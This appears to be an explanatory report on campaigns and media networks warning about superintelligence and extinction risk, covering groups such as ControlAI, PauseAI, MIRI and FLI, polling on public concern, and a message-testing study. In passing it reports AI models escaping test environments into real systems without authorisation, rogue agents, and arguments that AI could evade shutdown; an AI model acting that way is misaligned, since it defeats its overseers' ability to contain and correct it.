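# Public campaigns and media networks that warn about advanced AI: methods and evidence

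## What these campaigns are and who runs them

Public campaigns about advanced AI warn ordinary people, and through them their governments, that companies may soon build AI systems nobody can control. Most began in 2023 or later. The organisations behind them include podcast networks, protest groups, research institutes that have taken up publicity, and a foundation run by marketers. The campaigns draw on the "AI safety" community, a group of researchers and donors with a strong base in the San Francisco Bay Area who had worried about this risk for years before the public heard of it.

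### What the campaigners fear

The campaigns warn mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. The British campaign group ControlAI instead defines it on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", and warns that it could arrive before 2030.

These campaigns argue, roughly, that leading AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. Engineers train such systems on vast amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and the result behaves in ways its makers neither chose nor fully understand. Nobody has a reliable method for giving a system the aims its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. The campaigns warn that a system with the wrong aims and far greater abilities than its makers would escape their control, and that people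 might not survive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, makes the starkest version of this argument. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) repeated the thesis of its book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI answers the common objection that someone could just pull the plug by saying that AI agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves without human help.

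Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all people. Existential risk also includes the possibility that people survive but permanently lose control.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story from April 2026, reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. They think the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate how complicated the real world is. The story cites no survey to support "most", and some eminent scientists side with the campaigners, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, who endorsed MIRI's book. The story also came out before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer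 systems without authorisation, as PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* recounts. Those incidents are evidence about how well companies contain their current models, but they don't settle whether a later model would kill everyone.

### The organisations

The AI Risk Network, in Baltimore, makes podcasts and videos about extinction risk for people outside the technology world. Its founder, John Sherman, is a Peabody Award-winning journalist who started the show *For Humanity* in late 2023 after reading about the subject and becoming alarmed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research, policy advice and publicity. In 2025 it announced in *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* that Sherman would build a network of such shows and turn AI risk into a "kitchen-table conversation".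 The AI Risk Network's funding appeal, *Amplifying AI extinction risk awareness before it's too late*, lists $160,000 from CAIS out of about $199,000 received by then.

ControlAI and PauseAI are campaign groups that work in different ways. ControlAI is a professional nonprofit led by its founder, Andrea Miotti. Its staff inform the public, help people contact their representatives, and brief lawmakers. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers since November 2024. PauseAI is a volunteer movement. Its charter describes a federation of local groups and chapters that share a mission and a message but otherwise have considerable autonomy (PauseAI, 2026). PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leaders. PauseAI estimates that around 500 people joined its 2026 march through London, which it describes as the largest protest ever to focus on AI safety.

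MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) took up public communication after years of other work. From 2000 to about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. It now does only a little alignment research, and has a communications team of roughly seven people and a second team that drafts treaty texts and briefs officials. It leaves protests to others because it does not consider them one of its strengths. FLI was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It buys advertising, pays creators (people who make videos or podcasts for their own online audiences), and builds alliances. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and plans campaigns using messages "proven to move people from concern to action".

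The Seismic Foundation's founder, Sander Volten, previously worked at 180, a creative agency with more than 300 people, according to Women's Forum's *Sander Volten*. Seismic began with audience research, much as an advertiser would. For Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), it surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe and identified the five groups closest to taking civic action on AI.

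Funding varies widely between these groups. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, and FLI has said it could put up to $8 million into one advertising campaign, while The AI Risk Network, at the time of its appeal, had raised enough to cover about four months of its costs. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that grassroots groups have been badly underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, and so is well informed but has a stake in the argument.

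### What they ask for

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere. MIRI's demand is broader because it covers systems that companies are building today. MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems of the day) worldwide. It also makes a smaller request for an "off-switch", meaning rules and controls over computing power that would let governments halt development later. Neither group objects to AI as such, and MIRI says it would be a tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems.

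PauseAI asks for a temporary stop until binding international safety standards are in place. PauseAI (2024) proposed halting the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Every leading developer has long since passed that threshold. The 2026 charter instead refers only to "the most powerful AI systems".

FLI promotes a statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories. Its big advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, asks for much less. Hardin (2026) reports in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign seeks "commonsense" federal and state safety rules. The advertising copy that Hardin quotes is about working hands and raising sons, and does not mention extinction.

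The AI Risk Network and Seismic aim first to inform the public. The network reasons that podcasts educate people, who then pressure leaders, and that this pressure leads to regulation, though the network doesn't name a particular law. Seismic speaks of awareness, understanding, urgency and action.

These differences affect how to judge the results. A state law that kept companion chatbots away from children would count as a success for FLI's advertisements but would do almost nothing for MIRI's objective. MIRI's staff expect ordinary politics to reduce strong proposals to useless compromises, so they refuse to soften their message, although several people have advised them to. They say many staff at more diplomatic organisations privately agree with them. The argument for the diplomatic approach is that a group with moderate demands can find partners.

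In March 2026 FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI and Seismic signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the signatories want a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, mandatory labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Groups such as teachers' unions can support these demands without believing that AI will kill anyone.

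Whatever its goal, a campaign needs a call to action, which is the specific thing it asks its audience to do. ControlAI asks people to write to their representative. PauseAI asks them to march, sign petitions and email policymakers. In 2024, MIRI made the more modest request that people talk to friends and family about the risk, find out where they get stuck, and vote with the risk in mind.

### From elite institutions to mass audiences

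For most of its history the AI safety community did not try to reach the general public. The main steps in the change were these:

- From about 2016: over the ten years to 2026, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to make elite institutions take existential risk seriously. By The Philadelphia Inquirer's account the money created a pipeline of people who went to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the US government.
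- 2023: a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers and executives signed open letters that asked for a pause and ranked extinction risk with nuclear war. MIRI changed its strategy the same year.
- 2024: in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) the institute named "broad public communication and policy change" as its new top priority. ControlAI began its briefings of lawmakers in November.
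- 2025: the turn to mass audiences. CAIS hired Sherman, Seismic published its survey, and MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. FLI opened a programme to pay creators and has since funded 30 projects.
- Early 2026: FLI launched its advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina in February, and the declaration followed in March. In Berkeley about a dozen established creators finished the eight-week Frame Fellowship, which required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.
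- Autumn 2026: a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic drew a vast audience. By October, groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of election money, as Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported. They work through super PACs, US committees that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

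MIRI has given the fullest explanation of why it changed course. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Then, after ChatGPT, it saw policymakers discuss extinction risk seriously, and an international agreement to halt development began to look less hopeless than a technical solution. MIRI called this "a glimmer of hope" and said that public opinion would have to shift further before governments acted. Politicians want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as public demand for it grows. MIRI judged that a campaign aimed only at policymakers would be expensive and probably not enough.

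Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and set up Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems can evade human control. A couple of years later, Ladish concluded that there was now plenty of such research but that the field lacked people who could explain it. Michael Dickens reached a similar conclusion in a review commissioned by Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. The review covered 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations, and Dickens judged advocacy and communication to be neglected.

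ControlAI also reached more people through established creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video that it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million. These creators do not always share ControlAI's alarm about AI. Hank Green, whose science channel *SciShow* ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, told the reporters, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'".

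Years of work on elites had also left the wider public largely unmoved. Seismic's research found that people rank existential risk lowest among their possible concerns about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. That ranking measures salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, which is easy to confuse with their opinion on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI" when pollsters tested the principles of the March declaration. Hardly anyone would reject that statement, and people can agree with it without ever thinking about it again. Both findings come from organisations that campaign on the issue, but they are consistent with each other. The campaigners saw a public that already tended to agree with them but did not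 think the issue was very important.

When MIRI announced its new strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter predicted that the institute would win little political influence and would put people off technical research that might have helped. MIRI makes fairly restrained claims for its book. It says that members of Congress have described the book as valuable to their thinking, and that it "remains to be seen" how much of this turns into action.

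It is harder to establish what would have happened without the campaigns. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X, warning that AI could end humanity. The next day Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the post's views at over 115 million, about seventy times the audience of ControlAI's paid video. That autumn MIRI declared that "the global conversation on AI has begun", citing Coxon's resignation, calls for a slowdown from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. Most of this came from inside the companies, and it might all have happened even if nobody had written the book or paid a single YouTuber. But years of campaigning may also have taught millions of people what Coxon was talking about, and the post might have drawn little attention without it.

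## Deciding what a campaign should change

A campaign about AI can try to change four things:

- Awareness: whether people have heard that superintelligence might be dangerous, and could say roughly why.
- Opinion: what they answer when somebody asks them, for instance whether companies should slow down.
- Salience: how important they think AI is next to issues such as prices or health care.
- Action: whether they do anything, such as writing to a representative or changing their vote.

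Awareness, opinion, strength of concern and action are easy to confuse, mainly because campaigns like to quote polls, which measure opinion. A person who has never thought about AI can still tell an interviewer that it worries them, because the question introduces the idea. So a poll that finds widespread concern doesn't prove that people knew about the danger beforehand, care much about it, or will act.

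### What Americans say when pollsters ask

The campaigns start from a strong position on public opinion. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% of adults thought the pace was "about right".

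That result doesn't seem to depend on forcing people to choose. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 16% said they were not sure. The share who thought the pace was about right was lower there, at 19%, but 63% still said "too quickly".

Quinnipiac University asked the question closest to the campaigners' fear: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Together they make up the 73% that campaigners now quote. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll had 1,202 respondents, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın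 insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). It came out three weeks after the Anthropic researcher's public resignation and amid news of rogue AI agents, so concern may have been at a peak.

The research site Our World in Data compared five surveys, and its comparison is the best check on single polls. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, used only surveys with probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random. Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults in March 2026. Pew (3,488 adults), Gallup (3,270), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (1,320) and Ipsos (2,545) each questioned members of randomly recruited panels between May and October. In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI.

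The size of the gap between negative and positive views of AI depends a good deal on which answers a poll offers. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, leaving 52% more concerned and 9% more excited. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good. A campaign could truthfully say that either 9% or 34% of Americans are positive about AI, depending on which poll it cites.

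Roser left out opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up to answer, because their results can be badly wrong. In one, a fifth of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. This matters to campaigns because they often commission cheap online polls.

### How much of this opinion is the campaigners' opinion

American support for regulating AI is already very high, so a campaign that aims only to make people favour some regulation has few people left to persuade. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 81% in the same poll put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation. The Annenberg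 Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view.

Campaigns that want a halt have more people to persuade. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. The largest group, 47%, chose to slow down.

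People also worry more about a somewhat different danger than the one the campaigns describe. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. MIRI and ControlAI argue mainly about loss of control, which comes second even among a public that says it fears for human survival.

The question's wording also matters when interpreting the 73%. It used the phrase "could potentially threaten", and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports a lower figure for a more strongly worded question: 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, and 45% were not. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports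 that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. These polls also differ in date and sample, so nobody can say exactly how much of the difference comes from wording. Anyone who quotes the 73% should include the question that was asked.

### The gap between concern and salience

The Seismic Foundation's survey is the fullest evidence that many people can be concerned about AI while still giving it low priority. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed nationally representative samples of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that, unprompted, respondents ranked AI below war, unemployment, climate change and mental health as a problem. Yet in various polls, including Seismic's, around 60% of people said they were concerned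 about losing control of AI, and only 31% of Seismic's respondents felt confident that AI would benefit humanity. Trippenbach works for Seismic, which bases its strategy on this gap between concern and priority, so it helps that other pollsters have found it too.

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 about their top two issues and the likelihood of human extinction from AI. It found that 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. The figures also imply that most of the 6% had some other reason for naming AI, though rounding could shift the proportions with numbers this small.

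Has this changed since the summer of 2026, with its rogue agents and resignations? At the top of the rankings it hasn't:

- In May, Shepard (2026), in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, reported the items in that title as leading national problems in Pew's polling.
- In early October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) found that inflation had led its list for four years and had become more important than ever.
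- In late October, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's poll.

AI may well have risen among the lower-ranked issues. The Argument's 6% dates from before the incidents and the resignation, and Ortutay and Sanders note that the data centres that run AI had become prominent in major midterm races. People who object to a data centre may have concerns other than extinction. Seismic's ranking covered five countries and these polls cover one, and they used different lists of issues, so comparing them can't show whether AI rose or fell between 2025 and 2026.

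About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. This does not establish that AI is a salient issue for them, because the question concerned the government's approach to AI, and respondents did not have to weigh AI against the price of food.

The choice of target greatly affects how many people a campaign still has to reach. A campaign to change opinion on the pace of AI has roughly a third of the public left to win over, whereas one to raise the issue's salience had 94% of voters still to reach, according to The Argument's figures.

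### Caring is not yet acting

Climate campaigners have had this problem for longer. Covering Climate Now's *If So Many Americans Care About Climate, Why Don't They Vote* (2026) reports that 11.2 million American citizens ranked climate change as their top issue but did not vote in 2024. The count comes from the Environmental Voter Project, which tries to get such people to vote. Donald Trump won that election by fewer than 2.3 million votes. Campaigns had already made these nonvoters aware of climate change, shaped their opinions on it and made it a priority for them.

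For AI the drop is probably steeper. If 38% of American adults are very concerned about human survival, that is around 100 million people. By early 2026 ControlAI had counted a little over 30,000 people in the United States and Britain who had contacted a lawmaker through its tools. Most of the 100 million have surely never heard of those tools, so the comparison is not a fair measure of ControlAI's work, but it suggests how little people commit to when they express concern in a poll.

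### When public opinion moves policy

Each campaign has a theory of change, the steps by which it expects its work to achieve its goal. These theories differ mostly over whether the public has to care before politicians will act.

Trippenbach and colleagues summarise political science research as showing that policymakers in democracies respond to what the public wants, at least in constituencies that are critical to them, and that an issue counts for more in policymaking when the public ranks it as important. Citing the political scientist Jason Barabas, they add that elites and institutions mainly determine the outcome when few people care about an issue. If that is right, a majority of 64% or 73% puts little pressure on policymakers while the public ranks AI as a low priority.

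They also cite research finding that campaigns on civil rights, climate and gun rights put their issues on the political agenda, and a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that have been credited with a policy outcome since 1945. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a list of groups that succeeded doesn't show how many tried. Interest groups also often work by lobbying, so the count may support talking to lawmakers directly as much as it supports campaigning to the public.

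### Raising salience so that politicians respond

Seismic and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, both argue that the public already agrees and now has to care. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) writes that AI "isn't yet extremely important" to the public. He argues that politicians fear public opinion, and above all fear being blamed for a disaster that people had warned them about.

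Wiblin's argument is strongest on what would follow if voters did care. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence. The work needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. Wiblin therefore thinks a US government that made this its top priority could easily stop the race at home, and could bargain with China or pressure it.

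But he thinks a government would go that far only if AI risk were the country's top priority, "or maybe the second or third". Seismic's goals require less public concern, because it wants to mobilise certain groups and create demand for regulation. It would do this by talking about everyday harms such as lost jobs. The next section discusses that choice of message.

The main objection is that campaigns may not be able to make an issue that prominent, or keep it so. In The Argument's discussion of its poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would raise the salience of AI. Democrats, for example, spoke about climate constantly before the 2020 election. *The Earth is sizzling, but climate isn't a hot topic for Democrats* (Riccardi, McDermott and Willingham, 2026) reported that by August 2026 affordability, Israel and the fight against Trump had overshadowed it, even in the Massachusetts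 primary of Ed Markey, a sponsor of the Green New Deal.

Danielle Deiseroth, who used to run the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, argues in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one* (2026) that generic climate messages *always* test well but don't bring real political benefits, because the issue isn't salient. The piece responds to researchers at UC Santa Barbara, who had found that emphasising climate helped politicians modestly. The point is disputed, but AI campaigns rely on the same kind of poll.

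Supporters of the salience theory can reply that a short burst of attention is worth having. Akehurst (2026), in *Did the 2026 heatwaves move public opinion?*, revives Anthony Downs's 1972 idea of the "issue-attention cycle". For years an issue worries only experts and activists. Then the public notices and demands action, but loses interest after seeing the costs. The institutions and policies set up while attention is high remain after it fades. Akehurst thinks this fits climate policy in Britain and Europe, where attention collapsed around the start of the war in Ukraine but much of the policy survived.

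Wiblin expects AI incidents to cause sudden jumps in concern. If he is right, a campaign needs to make sure that enough people already know what they want the government to do when an incident comes, but it doesn't have to produce the surge in concern by itself. This is plausible, though the campaign's contribution would then be very hard to separate from the incident's.

### Briefing lawmakers one by one

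ControlAI first tries to raise awareness of extinction risk. Under its Direct Institutional Plan, staff try to meet every relevant lawmaker, explain the risk "without mincing words", and ask for support, "systematically and repeatedly". In ControlAI's account of its work, Andrea (2026) argues that awareness of the risk "barely exists" among decision-makers and the public, and that without it nobody will make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence. Lawmakers who understand the danger would then speak out and press for national bans. Next, a coalition of countries would treat superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war and enforce a ban with inspections and sanctions, as countries already do for nuclear weapons.

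The claim about awareness and Quinnipiac's 73% can both be true, because the poll presented the idea to respondents, while ControlAI's staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the risk. The claim also dates from March 2026, before the summer's incidents, and presumably fewer lawmakers are unaware of the risk now.

The plan's main attraction is that fewer than 15 people could attempt it, because they would need to reach hundreds of lawmakers rather than millions of voters. About half of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefs go on to support its campaign. The plan also suits an issue that gets little public attention, because a lawmaker whose voters aren't asking about superintelligence has probably not taken a position and has no reason to resist hearing about it.

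The main objection comes from the same low salience. A lawmaker risks very little by signing a statement, but much more by voting to ban something that large companies badly want to build. If voters don't care, the lawmaker gains nothing from standing firm. Andrea writes that ControlAI has "proven" that engaging democratic institutions directly works. Its results up to then were supporters, two debates in the House of Lords, hearings in Canada and an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill awaiting discussion. These results show that lawmakers will listen and lend their names, but not yet that they will pass a law despite opposition.

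ControlAI replies that it doesn't rely on briefings alone. It also pays creators and gives constituents tools for writing to their representatives, so that lawmakers hear about the risk from voters too, and its theory includes informed governments "backed by public demand". Wiblin's remark about blame also helps answer the objection. A politician who has been briefed can't easily claim after a disaster that nobody warned them, and may want to act while voters still rank AI low among their worries.

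### Persuading experts and officials

The oldest theory in the field is that campaigns should try to influence elites and leave the public alone. It guided the technology donors who courted elite institutions. Its best argument comes from Barabas's finding, as Trippenbach and colleagues report it. If elites and institutions settle the issues that the public ignores, a few well-placed advisers can influence policy more than a million worried viewers can, for as long as the public ignores AI. Rules about testing models are also technical, and someone has to draft them. Quiet work also makes AI safety less likely to become identified with one party, a danger that a later section examines.

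Even without a campaign, public opinion gives such advisers some political protection. An official who proposes independent safety standards can point to the 86% who support them.

Trippenbach and colleagues object that the companies can use the same quiet route and have far more money. They cite the technology lobby, the Trump administration's friendliness towards the industry, and the super PACs that AI interests have modelled on the cryptocurrency industry's successful ones. They expect policy to favour faster development by default unless there is large-scale public pressure. MIRI turned to the public for much the same reason.

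A defender of the quiet route could answer that elites no longer agree. By October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders report, even leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while Trump was resisting because of competition with China. When powerful people disagree, expert advice can influence the outcome. But the disagreement also lets a determined president overrule the experts, who have no votes to threaten him with. The quiet route therefore looks better suited to modest technical rules that nobody powerful strongly opposes than to the worldwide halt that MIRI wants.

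## Choosing which AI risks to talk about

Campaigners who believe superintelligence could kill everyone disagree about whether to say so first. ControlAI and MIRI bring up extinction straight away. The Seismic Foundation thinks campaigns should begin with present harms, meaning damage people can already see or expect soon, above all lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children. A campaign rarely gets more than a minute of a stranger's attention, so it can't cover everything. The danger it picks also affects what its supporters will later ask politicians to do.

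### The case for leading with extinction

ControlAI's home page opens with the line "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war", followed by a call to prohibit superintelligence. A separate campaign page lists people who have given such warnings, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The headline doesn't explain how AI would kill people, so it works only if the audience trusts the experts or is at least startled that the companies' own chief executives agree with them.

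*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the MIRI book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, names both the act to prevent and its result in its title. The word "anyone" also answers the common argument that America should build superintelligence before China does. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the title isn't hyperbole, though MIRI still aims to help the world avoid that outcome. But the title leaves no room for doubt, so someone who thinks superintelligence carries a one-in-ten chance of disaster will think the title is false, even though they have good reason to support much of what MIRI wants.

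The book did find admirers with very different politics. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) look back at the book's first year. They mention praise from Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and recall that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress. Praise from famous people doesn't show how many ordinary readers changed their minds. A later section takes up that question by looking at an event about the book at Harvard.

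Bluntness also has a political purpose. MIRI argued in 2024 that it helps to have even unpopular measures "in the Overton window", the range of policies that people are willing to discuss seriously. On this view, no politician can propose a halt to AI development if nobody has asked for one. The message also has to suit the campaign's goal, because a parent who joins out of concern about chatbots may well stop campaigning once the state passes a law about them.

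### The case for leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the blunt approach had already been tried without success. When they wrote in November 2025, warnings of extinction had been prominent for about three years, and no mass movement had followed. They cite Google search data, in which interest in "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk, but was very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the lawsuit over a chatbot's part in it.

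Search data is weak evidence for this, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, because it jumps with the news and doesn't predict lasting engagement. Their claim is also dated because they wrote before the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 and the Anthropic researcher's public resignation.

Seismic's supporters also want to prevent catastrophe, so its strategy has a second step. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to laws that require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection. Once those rules exist, governments could apply them to far more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one agenda.

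They call the comparison a heuristic and don't predict that AI will follow the same course. Lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots or a symbolic ban, which would calm the public without building any capacity to deal with larger dangers. Companies might also dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic. Seismic's approach therefore depends on jobs and children motivating more people, and on the resulting laws reaching beyond those two issues. Seismic has tested only part of the first claim and none of the second.

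### How the message test worked

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States to find out which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers kept the messages similar in length.

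They used MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw 15 screens with four randomly chosen messages on each, and picked the most and the least compelling of the four. Suppose one screen had shown these messages, which are invented here for illustration:

- A: AI could take the job you trained for.
- B: Chatbots are befriending children behind their parents' backs.
- C: AI will make a few rich companies richer.
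- D: Superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

A respondent who sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as most compelling and D as least compelling has ranked A above the other three, and B and C above D. These two choices give five of the six possible pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. The next screen might show D with three other messages.

Over 15 screens, each person sees a given message about three times, and it is shown about 3,500 times across the whole sample. A simple score for a message is the percentage of showings in which people picked it as most compelling minus the percentage in which they picked it as least compelling. If people picked D as best 15% of the time and as worst 40%, its score would be −25. A message picked equally often as best and worst would score zero.

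The method makes respondents choose between messages. On an ordinary rating scale, a respondent can call all 18 "very convincing", which doesn't help a campaign that can afford only one advertisement decide which message to use.

| Theme | Overall result | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Strong among people aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | Strong among women and the same older group; second choice of non-parents |
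| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Did best with Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive | Did best at ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least persuasive, largely because of one message | Did better at ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Worst or second worst in most groups; fourth of six at ages 18 to 24 |

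The mental health result shows how much a single wording can matter. One of the three messages on that theme told a story about an AI that "was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real". People disliked it, and without it the theme's average rises to zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that theme matters more than wording, and the low scores for extinction across nearly all groups support that conclusion. But they tested only three messages about extinction, and a better one may exist.

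In their focus groups, participants cared deeply about work but rarely saw losing it as a political matter. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. When discussing children, participants kept returning to the deaths of Raine and of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida. A campaign that wants people to contact a representative might therefore do better with children than with jobs, even though jobs scored higher.

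### What a ranking leaves out

MaxDiff scores are relative. Respondents must choose a least compelling message on every screen, so some of the 18 messages would score below zero even if all were highly persuasive. Extinction ranked last because people found the other themes more compelling, but its messages may still have had an effect.

The test also relied on respondents' own predictions of which message would make them likely to act. The researchers did not observe whether people acted, for example by offering them a petition to sign. Nor did they measure beliefs before and after, or compare the respondents with people who had seen no messages. This matters because a message can score well by repeating what people already think. Most people have worried about losing a job, but far fewer have heard a reason to fear superintelligence, so an extinction message might score lower and still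 change more minds.

Averages can also mislead a group that needs only a few committed people. In the invented example, respondents preferred message D in 15% of choices even though it scored −25. PauseAI, which runs on volunteers, might prefer a message that most people reject but a small minority can't stop thinking about. Seismic wants broad public demand, so the average suits it better.

Two of the paper's four authors work for Seismic, which had already built its strategy around everyday harms. The respondents came from commercial online panels with demographic quotas, so the earlier caution about opt-in polls probably applies here too. Americans in October 2025 probably did rank jobs and children above extinction, since other surveys have found the same order. But given these limitations, the paper's conclusion that extinction "is not an effective theme" goes further than its evidence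 supports.

### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations:

- Fear of death: according to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding on more tightly to what they already believe.
- Exponential growth: people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. A forecast in which AI systems speed up their own improvement therefore feels unrealistic.
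- Self-reference: people remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested none of the three explanations. Their respondents ranked messages but answered no questions about anxiety, growth or how close the danger felt, so the ranking would look the same if people had calmly concluded that extinction was unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues say they are inferring the explanations from research in other fields.

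Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, which seems to date from 2023, reports another survey, on the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of those surveyed, 31.2% disagreed. The most common reason they gave, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more, and many people named climate change. Another 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet. Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

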